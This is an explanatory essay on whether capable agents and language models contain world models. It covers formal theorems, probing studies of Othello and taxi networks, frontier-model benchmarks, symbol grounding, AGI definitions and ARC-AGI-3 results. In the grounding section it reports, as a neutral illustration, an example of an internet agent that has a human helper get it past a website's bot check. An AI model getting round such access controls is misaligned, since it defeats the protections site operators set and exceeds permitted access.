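A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse option as long as that option's chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. It can't switch at 1, because a 15% chance is less than half of 85%.

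The robot's best chance of success depends only on how often the door opens, because the robot can always get back to the door eventually and the goal has no time limit. The outsider can ask similar questions about every other action and state to build a complete model of the environment. Estimating each probability takes only about as many questions as there are pushes, so the proof doesn't require the agent to be good at every conceivable goal.

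### How accurate the recovered model is

The guarantee for each probability is

error ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)))

Each push adds two sub-goals, reaching the door to push it and getting the right result, and the button adds one. A depth of 101 therefore means 50 pushes. For a door that opens half the time, the bound gives these figures:

| Depth, *n* | Failure rate, *d* | Largest possible error |
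|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 10,001 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 10,001 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

In the last row, an agent that achieves only 1% of the best possible success rate on very long goals reveals as much as a perfect agent does on goals of depth 101. This is because a bad choice is very unlikely to succeed over a long series. If the door opens half the time, the chance of more than 2,600 openings in 5,000 pushes is only about 0.2%. A robot that chose this outcome over "at most 2,600", which is almost certain, would fall below the 1% standard.

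The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the door breaks on one push in a thousand, the possible error for a perfect agent at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the standard with a model that leaves out rare accidents like this one. Richens and colleagues find this intuitive, since an agent with limited skill only needs to model common events.

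### Agents with narrower aims

The bound is useless at a depth of 1, where its formula divides by zero. Richens and colleagues therefore prove separately that an agent can be perfect without a world model if its goals depend only on what happens immediately after its next action.

Suppose a robot has to light a lamp immediately, and the red and blue buttons are equally likely to work. The buttons are equally good choices whether that probability is 1% or 99%, so we can't infer the probability from the robot's choice. If one button is more likely to work, the robot only needs to know which one. It can handle every immediate goal with a list of the best action for each result it might want, and the list doesn't need to contain any probabilities.

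An agent with one long-term goal is an intermediate case. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about*, an informal account of a related proof, considers an agent that collects as much as possible of one kind of reward. Someone who knows nothing about how the environment works, and then learns what the agent does in each state, gains log₂(number of actions) bits of information about the environment per state. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is 20 × 2.32, or about 46 bits. A full description of the environment would need infinitely many bits, because probabilities can have endless decimal places. The essay says this result is far from showing that the agent has a world model.

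This helps explain how a narrow system can excel at its task while knowing little about its surroundings. A program that chooses loans only to maximise this year's profit could work with a ranking of options. The theorem starts to apply when the program has to pursue many different goals over many steps and can't know in advance which goals it will be given.

### An experiment with twenty states

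Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on random wandering that lasted from 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. To recover the agents' models, they used simpler questions than those in the proof, such as whether the agent would rather try for ten successes in a row or for *k* failures in a row. If its preference changes at around *k* = 20, then

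*P*¹⁰ = (1 − *P*)²⁰

and *P* is about 0.38.

| Longest goals in the questions | Average error, agents trained for 500 steps | Average error, agents trained for 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Longer questions more than halved the error for the experienced agents but barely reduced it for the others. This makes sense, since questions cannot extract knowledge an agent doesn't have.

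All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked because they did fairly well on average. This is encouraging, since real agents also tend to be good at some things and very bad at others.

However, every agent in the experiment had built an explicit world model from its wandering and used it to plan. The recovery method used only the agents' choices, so the experiment was a fair test of the method. But it can't show that an agent trained without a model ends up with one. Only the proof supports that more controversial claim.

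### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that can't observe their whole environment. The theorem's original assumptions excluded both cases, which left open the possibility that such agents could do without a world model.

Acting at random can keep an agent's choices from revealing what the outsider wants to estimate only if its failure rate can be as high as one half. In the door example, a robot could toss a coin to choose between the buttons. The chances of the two options add up to 100%, so it would succeed half the time whatever *k* was. That is always at least half of the best possible chance, so the robot would stay within the allowed failure rate while its choices revealed nothing. Below a failure rate of one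 half, the robot has to favour the better option whenever the difference is large enough, so the outsider can still make an estimate from the point where its preference changes, though a less exact one. With 50 pushes, a door that opens half the time and a failure rate of 0.25, the largest possible error is about 0.14, compared with 0.08 for an agent that doesn't act at random.

The result about hidden states covers even an environment where everything looks the same to the agent, so it never knows where it is. The agent can still succeed by wandering at random, because it has all the time it needs and will eventually reach the door and push it, though it might never find out that it has achieved the goal. The only intelligent decision it has to make is which button to press at the start, and for that it must know how often the door opens.

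Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive and explains that it depends on the goals referring to the true state of the world, not to what the agent sees. If they referred only to what the agent sees, an agent to which everything looked the same could be perfect without knowing any of the probabilities. Most real tasks have some time limit, and a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false, since wandering at random would no longer be a good strategy.

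The extension also shows that the theorem has little to do with navigation. The goals in the proof test whether the agent knows a probability and can do some arithmetic with it. That is part of having a world model, but someone could know how often every door in a building opens and still be bad at getting to the right room on time.

Cifuentes's third result reduces the range of goals the agent must be able to handle, which makes the theorem harder to dismiss as a claim about agents with impossibly broad abilities. The goal "at most 3 openings in 10 pushes" can be met by 176 different orders of successes and failures. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, such as either a run of successes or a run of failures, as in the experiment. For agents that don't act at random, the error also shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

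### When the environment changes

The 2025 theorem is about new goals in a familiar environment. Richens and Everitt had already shown in 2024 that if an agent with familiar goals can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment, it must have learned a causal model, meaning one that represents what causes what.

Adapting to new goals and adapting to a changed environment require different knowledge. Suppose a factory motor sometimes overheats, and a warning lamp comes on whenever it does. To achieve new goals there, a robot needs to know how often its actions lead to a hot motor and a lit lamp, but not which causes the other. If someone then disconnects the lamp, a robot that knows the heat turns on the lamp will expect the motor to keep overheating, while one that knows only that the two occur together can't tell whether a dark lamp means a cool motor.

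Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Even an agent that adapts only to new goals has some causal knowledge, because its model predicts the effects of its own actions. But it could fully satisfy the conditions of the 2025 theorem and still fail after a change in its environment that a causal model would have let it handle. Since people usually expect a generally intelligent system to handle both new goals and new environments, the 2024 result may matter more for the question, although it also requires more of the agent.

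### What the agent itself has

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan or understands its environment. The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models*, but "contain" describes the result more accurately than "need".

A robot could answer the door questions by looking up which button to press in a table. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, so a table with 50 questions about each would have 100,000 entries. A computer could easily store that, unlike Block's table of conversations. The outsider could recover every probability from the robot's answers, because the table encodes them indirectly. But the robot couldn't use them for anything besides answering those questions, such as predicting what would happen if it pushed two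 doors in turn.

Whether this robot has a world model depends on how one reads the definition. The table contains the right information, but only the outsider can use it to make predictions. A defender of the claim that capable agents need world models could answer that this table, like Block's, would become too large if the robot had to handle every goal, since Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. The obvious alternative to the table is a set of probabilities that the robot itself could use. This argument is plausible, but it concerns what is practical, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

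In Richens and colleagues' theorem, the probabilities recovered from an agent's behaviour have to match the real environment, so a robot that presses buttons without regard to how the door behaves will not pass. This distinguishes their method from that of Virgo and colleagues, whose observer reads a model into the agent's behaviour. An older tradition in decision theory does something similar to that observer, by working out which beliefs and desires would make someone's choices reasonable. Richens and colleagues note that one could fit such beliefs even to an agent that acts purely at random.

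The method can also miss knowledge. An agent may understand its environment but plan so badly that it fails most of its goals, and an observer could then learn little from its choices about what it knows. Poor performance is therefore not evidence that a system has no world model.

### Whether any real agent qualifies

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper about language models that simulate environments for other AI agents, overstates the theorem by citing it as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. Nobody has shown that any real system meets the theorem's conditions in the open world, where much is hidden, probabilities change, and many things can't be undone. For example, a lender can't restore a borrower's earlier circumstances and make the same loan again.

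The theorem also sets a standard that a good learner might not meet. The robot must press a button before it has ever pushed the door, and its success is measured against that of a robot that already knows the odds. A robot that would learn the odds after twenty pushes can still press the wrong button. On Wang's or Chollet's view, it might be more intelligent than the robot that already knows them. Richens and colleagues accept that agents will have to learn as they go when nobody can work out the dynamics in advance. A quick learner would presumably end up with a world model, but the theorem doesn't require it to start with one.

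Lu, Wu and colleagues make the most direct criticism in *World Models in Pieces* (2026). They prove that if an agent is imperfect and chooses actions based only on its goal and the current state, no limit below 100% on its failure rate can hold for goals of every depth. Small shortcomings can add up over a long series of sub-goals, as a model's errors do over a long plan. The 2025 theorem still holds, because it assumes a limit on the failure rate only up to some chosen depth. But Richens and colleagues also say that one can recover a model as accurate as one likes by making the goals long enough, and an imperfect agent of this kind can't stay within any such limit as the goals get longer.

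Lu and colleagues expect real agents to know some parts of their environment well and others badly, so they test one transition at a time and guarantee the accuracy of the agent's model only for transitions where the agent passes. In one comparison with goals of depth 100, their method limited the error to 0.67%, while the 2025 bound allowed 5.31%. However, the testers must already know a transition's true probability, or have a good estimate of it, to decide whether the agent passes, so the method can only confirm knowledge that the testers already have.

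They also tried the method in a maze with 625 positions. When they put a key and a door in places where the agent had succeeded, it found the key and opened the door by a nearly ideal route. When they put a pen and paper in places where it had failed, it wandered erratically and often got stuck in loops. These agents also planned with explicit models, so the experiment shows that agents perform poorly where their knowledge is patchy, but it doesn't show that every capable agent has such a model.

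Real systems probably have patchy world models, which weakens Brooks's position less than the 2025 theorem seems to. An agent that needs to do only a few things well can have accurate knowledge of a few critical steps and none of the rest. The wider its range of long-term goals, the fewer such gaps it can have. But the theorem doesn't show how much of the world a particular system models, because that depends on which goals the system can achieve. To find out, someone has to test it on those goals or look inside it.

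## Whether language models contain models of the world

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text, without building in a model of what the text describes. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called such systems "stochastic parrots", arguing that they string words together according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. On this view, a model that writes correctly about a city has learned only what people write about it, and nothing about its streets.

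Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, has argued that predicting text well enough requires understanding the world behind it. He asks people to imagine a detective novel that ends by naming the murderer. All the suspects' names appear throughout the book, so counting words won't help much in predicting the final name. A system that has kept track of who was where, and who was lying, will predict it better.

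Training rewards correct predictions however the network arrives at them, so either side could be right about a particular network. Researchers have mostly studied this question in small networks that are built like language models but learn a much simpler "language". They then know exactly what world the sequences come from.

### Reading a game board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps against another disc of its own colour, so a disc can change colour many times. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves. It had a vocabulary of 60 moves and no information about the board or the rules, yet it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

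To find out whether the network kept track of the board, they used probes, which are small, separate programs that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. After each move, a layer of Othello-GPT produces a list of 512 numbers. The simplest kind of probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each square, like the lender's scorecard. Researchers fit the weights on games where they know what is on the square, then test the probe on new games. If its predictions are accurate, the activity must contain information about what is on the square.

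These simple probes got about 20% of squares wrong. A more powerful probe, a small neural network, got only 1.7% wrong. A powerful probe might be computing the board state rather than reading it from the model, so the researchers also tried it on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT. There it got about 26% wrong, so the model's representation of the board came from training.

A network could contain a representation of the board without using it. Intervention experiments test for this by changing the network's internal activity and observing its output. Li and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's activity until the probe decoded a different board, for example one with a single disc flipped. Othello-GPT then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board, so it can't have memorised the position.

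*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the simple probes had done badly. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. Suppose one of the 512 numbers is 1 for that player's disc and −1 for the opponent's. A black disc then gives 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so no fixed weight can turn the number into "black". The number does show whether the disc is "mine", and simple probes trained to detect that worked well. Since a probe finds only what its designers thought to look for, a failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks something.

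The result holds across different network designs. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and found the board's layout in all of them with up to 99% accuracy.

### A taxi network and its impossible city

The legality of a network's moves can be a poor test of whether it represents the state of its world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions because the columns are so rarely full.

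Vafa and colleagues then trained networks on taxi rides in Manhattan. They represented the borough as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street, and each ride as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or south-west. One network learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random wandering. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips.

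Their main test used pairs of rides that had reached the same corner by different routes and had the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both, so the researchers checked whether each network treated the two rides alike. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's proposed turn with a random legal one.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Pairs treated alike | Valid rides, no detours | Valid rides, 1% chance of a detour per turn | Valid rides, 75% chance |
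|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | almost 100% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random wandering | almost 100% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of rides would include at least one (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). The success rate fell by 30 percentage points, roughly the drop one would expect if a single detour nearly always made a ride fail.

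Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the wandering network's routes. The map had streets running in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. Occasional mistakes in the routes couldn't explain this, because adding mistakes at the same rate to correct routes produced a map much closer to the real Manhattan. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the true map.

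### The map inside the taxi network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the wandering network and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the activity at least 90% of the time. They could also move the taxi. They took rides that were one turn from the destination and shifted the network's record of its position to another corner, from which a different turn would reach the destination:

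new activity = old activity − 1.5 × (pattern for the old corner) + 1.5 × (pattern for the new corner)

In 200 trials, the network chose the right turn for the new corner 93% of the time. It chose that turn 8% of the time when the researchers used patterns for random corners, and never when they made no change. Beckmann and colleagues also found activity, which they call a goal compass, that encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations.

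They attribute the impossible streets to crowding. The patterns for some 4,500 corners lie mostly in 244 dimensions, so they overlap, and the average angle between a corner's pattern and the most similar one is 48°. Since cos 48° is about 0.67, a signal of strength 1 for the right corner also activates the similar one at 0.67. In this simplified picture, the network confuses the two if noise adds 0.33 to the wrong corner. If the signal weakens to 0.5, noise of about 0.17 is enough. The signal was weakest when a taxi had already driven a long way and was still far from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1% of those in ordinary rides but 5.4% of those in a test like the one that produced the impossible map. Many confusions were harmless because corners with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns.

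When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct corner, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success under heavy detours rose only from 63% to 72%, so the network has trouble with detours partly because it loses track of where it is, but probably not only for that reason.

The original verdict still looks right for the networks that learned from efficient routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% to 17% of intersections from these networks, which failed almost every time they faced heavy detours. Baumgartner (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar contrast in small grids, where a network trained on random exploration formed a map and those trained to plan the best routes kept relying on the list of directions. This is plausible, since someone who only takes the quickest way to work has little need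 of a map. The wandering network formed a map from descriptions of journeys alone, which counts against 蒋's explanation that the taxi failures occurred because language models have only such descriptions and no mental map.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be by fitting an ellipse to its orbit. Isaac Newton explained the ellipse by a force that applies to much else besides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law. They trained one on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it a little further on a related task, which was to give the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. According to Newton,

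*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where the *m*'s are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

The network's answers were poor. The researchers ran them through a program that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers, and it found a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). Three of the five left out distance. The data were good enough to recover Newton's law, since a simple method that received the true positions, velocities and masses did so in every sample.

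*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the failure to how the network received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, and the network began training with no information about which tokens stood for neighbouring places. It learned their order only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly work out a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues instead entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that the network learned to cope with its own errors.

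Their network learned a model like Kepler's or like Newton's depending on how many past positions it was given. With 100 positions, its activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, the figures were about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force. Its predictions were also better with 100 positions. A network can therefore fail a test for Newton's law because it has learned a different model, one that is accurate for orbits but would be little use for predicting the path of a rocket with its engine on.

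### One model or many partial rules

Vafa and colleagues interpret the orbit network differently, as having many piecemeal rules and no single law. In 2024, the researcher jylin04 and colleagues had similarly described Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics". In their account, the network updates its representation of the board using many narrow rules, each covering particular squares in particular situations, whereas a person would apply one rule to the whole board. This fits the probe and intervention results, because many narrow rules can together keep the representation fairly accurate.

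A single coherent model should behave differently from a collection of rules in a few ways. It should treat the same situation the same way however it arose, which the taxi test checked. If someone changes one fact in the model, everything that depends on that fact should change too. The model should also help the AI system answer new questions about the same world after only a few examples.

The 2025 study turned this last idea into a test. The researchers gave each Othello position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained a network further on 100 labelled games, and looked at how it labelled others. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to different games that lead to the same position, and should often label different positions differently. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), the network with a language model's design scored 0.70 for treating the same position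 alike. It scored 0.63 for telling apart positions that allowed different moves, but only 0.46 for telling apart positions that allowed the same moves. The network apparently relied partly on which moves were legal, which is all its training had rewarded. When the researchers trained another network to draw the board, it often got the discs wrong but still drew a board that allowed exactly the right moves.

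What the network had learned still helped it with a new task. After further training to identify which player had more discs on the board, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network with no earlier training on Othello. Having a world model therefore seems to be a matter of degree. Beckmann and colleagues suggest asking what a network represents, whether it uses those representations, and under what conditions the process fails.

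### Where frontier models still fail

Small networks like these are trained on only one kind of sequence, whereas frontier models are trained on text that covers Othello, Manhattan and Newton, and many reason at length before they answer. The best frontier models mostly no longer make the simplest mistakes in keeping track of a situation, but they still often mispredict what an action will change and seldom work out unfamiliar laws without help.

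In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about the seating of three people when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated the two sets alike only 21% of the time. A year later, in a small trial with five solar systems, Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet and a few values of the force, without saying what the values represented. Most of the models' estimates of the other values were poor, though Newton's law of gravitation surely appeared many times in their training data.

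*LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) had models navigate grids they could only partly see. Models without special training in reasoning often got stuck in loops, some longer than 100 steps. Only reasoning models navigated well, and GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the open model GPT-OSS-120B hardly ever hit an obstacle on the way to a goal. In an example from *HalluWorld* (2026), GPT-5.5 correctly counted 14 items in a crowded grid where GPT-4o had counted 15, but GPT-5.5 was off by one step on another question.

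Predicting change is harder. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tested seven frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on simulating an environment for other AI systems. With reasoning switched on, the models predicted the correct state 99% to 100% of the time when an action changed nothing, but only 19% to 25% of the time when it changed something. This is direct evidence of a weakness in their world models, since a world model has to predict the effects of actions.

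Models also struggle to learn how a world works when it differs from the one they have read about. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 simulated worlds with altered laws of motion. They told the models that the laws might be unfamiliar and let them choose experiments. To pass, a model had to predict new motions accurately and explain the law. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half within five. Both it and GPT-5.5 had the most trouble with hidden features, such as invisible particles or an extra dimension. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but gave slightly weaker explanations.

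In October 2026, Yang, Wang and colleagues also removed the warning in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*. They put 12 models in simulated rooms where the models could throw balls and build instruments, and where one law of physics was usually different. GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did. In one room, a force drove a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object briefly paused the force. When the ball started moving again, GPT-6 Astra dropped its planned experiment to find out why. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued with its plan after observing a similar restart.

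The standard was strict, because a report had to state the law correctly and support every claim with experiments. Claude Opus 5 also got the law right in 16.7% of runs, but the AI judge never accepted its evidence. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a clue and told it to look for a law, its rate rose to 28.6%, so part of the difficulty was noticing that there was a law to find. Many people would miss such a law too, and a model that misses it may still contain a lot of knowledge about how ordinary objects move.

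### Whether text can be about the world

Even a perfect map inside a network might not refer to anything. Suppose someone swapped "east" and "west" everywhere in the taxi data. A network trained on the new data would predict just as well, and its activity could be identical except for which word goes with which direction. Nothing inside either network could show whether it mapped the real Manhattan or its mirror image.

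In 1990 Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Bender and Alexander Koller offered a newer version in 2020, in which an octopus taps an undersea cable that two people on separate islands use to exchange messages, and learns to imitate one of them. The octopus can keep up small talk, but when the other person is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has no useful advice because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks.

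Defenders of language models reply that most text is about the world, so it reflects the world's structure. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that simple probes could read the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Llama 2, which had learned only from text. Beckmann and colleagues cite two conditions that philosophers have proposed for representing the world: something inside a system shares the world's structure, and the system uses that structure. They argue that the taxi network meets both. A critic can reply that the network would meet them equally well in the mirrored city. The structure is real, but it doesn't by itself determine what the words refer to.

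Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that an intelligent machine needs grounding, a consistent tie between its symbols and something outside them, but not a body. Harnad had proposed connecting symbols to the senses, and many people have concluded that a body is necessary. Ma and Narayanan define intelligence as having motivation, predicting signals, understanding causes and learning from experience. Language models can predict without grounding, but motivation requires it, because an agent has to rank some situations above others and patterns among symbols provide no ranking. To understand causes, an agent must act and see what follows, and to learn from experience it must also know which results are better. A digital environment with consistent rules can provide all of this without a body.

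Their example is an agent on the internet with instructions to earn money by a certain date. It could sell code fixes, track which work pays best and do more of it. A human helper could carry out its requests, such as getting past a website's bot check. What the agent writes about the money doesn't affect whether it arrives.

This is a good argument that a body isn't the only possible source of grounding, although the helper does have one. Someone who thinks that a feel for physical objects is part of intelligence will still reject the definition. Ma and Narayanan overstate their case when they say that a program that only manipulates symbols, without interacting, could not generalise beyond its training. Othello-GPT did so when it chose legal moves on boards that no game could produce. By their own account, a language model gains some grounding when it uses tools and receives the results.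 Many frontier models now do this, so the octopus resembles the models of 2020 more than today's.

### Testing an alien intelligence

Melanie Mitchell thinks researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. In the August 2026 Quanta Magazine podcast *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" that does not work as human minds do. She proposes adapting the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals, and cites the case of a horse that seemed to do mathematics as a warning.

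A horse named Clever Hans performed in Berlin in the early 1900s, answering sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was usually right only if he could see a questioner who knew the answer. People tensed slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when he reached it, and Hans had learned to stop at that moment. Harder sums would not have exposed this, since the questioner would have known those answers too. Pfungst needed a test in which doing arithmetic and watching people would give different answers.

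Researchers can make the same mistake with babies. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched a wooden shape try to climb a hill, and preferred a shape that helped it up to one that pushed it down. This suggested an early moral sense. Other psychologists noticed that the climber bounced at the top after being helped. When they moved the bounce to the scene where the climber was pushed down, infants tended to prefer the shape that pushed.

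By this standard, a high score on familiar questions is weak evidence that a language model contains a model of the world. Forced detours and invented laws of physics are better tests, because recalling the usual answer doesn't help with them. Failures need the same scrutiny as high scores. The wandering taxi network failed a well-designed test of whether it had a map, and only examining its internals showed that it had one but kept losing track of its position.

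## Whether better world modelling is progress toward general intelligence

Better world modelling is progress toward general intelligence only if it helps a system do a much wider range of things. A taxi network with a perfect map of Manhattan, for example, might still only be able to give directions there. People disagree about how wide the range of tasks must be and how well the system must do them.

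### Four standards

The best-known standard is in OpenAI's charter, which describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model probably marked the arrival of AGI. Franzen (2026) reports in *Welcome to the AGI era* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with those words.

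Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale in 2023 instead of a single threshold. They rate a system's performance separately from the range of tasks it can handle. Performance runs from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, through "competent", at least as good as the median skilled adult, to "superhuman". Deep Blue was far above competent, but only at chess. The language models of 2023 were general but only emerging. Morris and colleagues thought most people's idea of AGI matched a system both general and competent.

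In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors defined general intelligence in an AI system as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as reasoning, visual processing and storing long-term memories. Each ability counts for a tenth of a system's score. GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, scored 57% overall but zero for storing long-term memories.

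ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC puzzles, applies Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

A person or system can meet one of these standards and fail another. A bright school-leaver could easily meet ARC Prize's standard for learning but would not yet be useful in most skilled jobs. A system that had trained for each job on millions of examples might meet OpenAI's standard but fail ARC Prize's.

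*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) rates such definitions on how well they would let independent judges settle whether a system is AGI.

| Standard | Has a clear test | Requires breadth | Says whether autonomy counts | Says what to compare with | Stays comparable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
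| Morris and colleagues | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| ARC Prize | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |

OpenAI's standard does worst because it doesn't specify which occupations count, how good the work must be, or how much supervision and cost are acceptable. ARC Prize loses marks for stability because scores on ARC-AGI-2 can't be compared directly with scores on ARC-AGI-1. Aguilera Briones also records who wrote each definition and who can change it, but doesn't score this. OpenAI wrote its own standard and decides internally whether to revise it. That doesn't make the standard wrong, but it gives outsiders a reason to want another judge.

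As a trial, Aguilera Briones assessed the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim was supported only under a definition that lets the claimant choose the tasks. Hendrycks's standard also compares systems with a well-educated adult but requires parity on all ten abilities. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and the evidence quickly became dated. ARC Prize's standard counted against the claim largely because of low ARC-AGI-2 scores in 2025, which the next year's winner far surpassed.

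### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games, is the most direct test so far of whether a system can model an unfamiliar world and use the model. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out numbers, letters, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so knowledge of other games should help little. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine lessons from earlier ones.

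In a game called cd82, the player has a container of paint and has to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left of the screen. Winning it takes the four abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests:

- **Exploration:** pressing keys to find out that one turns the container and another dips it.
- **Modelling:** working out that the container's direction determines which side gets the paint.
- **Goal-setting:** guessing that the pattern in the corner is something to copy.
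- **Planning:** choosing an order of turns and dips that produces the pattern, and changing the plan if something unexpected happens.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs the first time it sees a game, compared with people. Thinking doesn't count as an action, but trying things at random uses up many actions. A game that allows every key and click has 4,096 + 6 = 4,102 possible actions at each turn, and about 17 million possible sequences of two actions. The designers also had programs play at random for up to a million steps and required that no level after the first could be won that way.

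ARC Prize reports that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48%, so a score of 100% is well above ordinary human play.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

The best models at first scored just 0.43% (GPT-5.5) and 0.18% (Claude Opus 4.7) on games that ARC Prize keeps off the internet. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to find out why they scored so low. AI tools did the first analysis, and people then checked the findings by hand.

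The most common failure was "true local effect, false world model". In cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. Opus never combined these correct observations into the rule that it should turn the container first and then dip it, and it scored zero.

Sometimes a model won a level with a false theory. In the game ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets. Models also mistook new games for old ones, as when GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout. Opus tended to commit to a neat but false theory, while GPT-5.5 would mention the right idea among several others and never act on it.

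GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the summer, scored 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. With the second harness and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the terse, precise notes Astra kept while it played, using a shorthand it made up for each game. One entry records the turn number, the player's coordinates, which way the player is facing and that the player is carrying nothing. Another lists which moving parts to extend or retract, and in what order.

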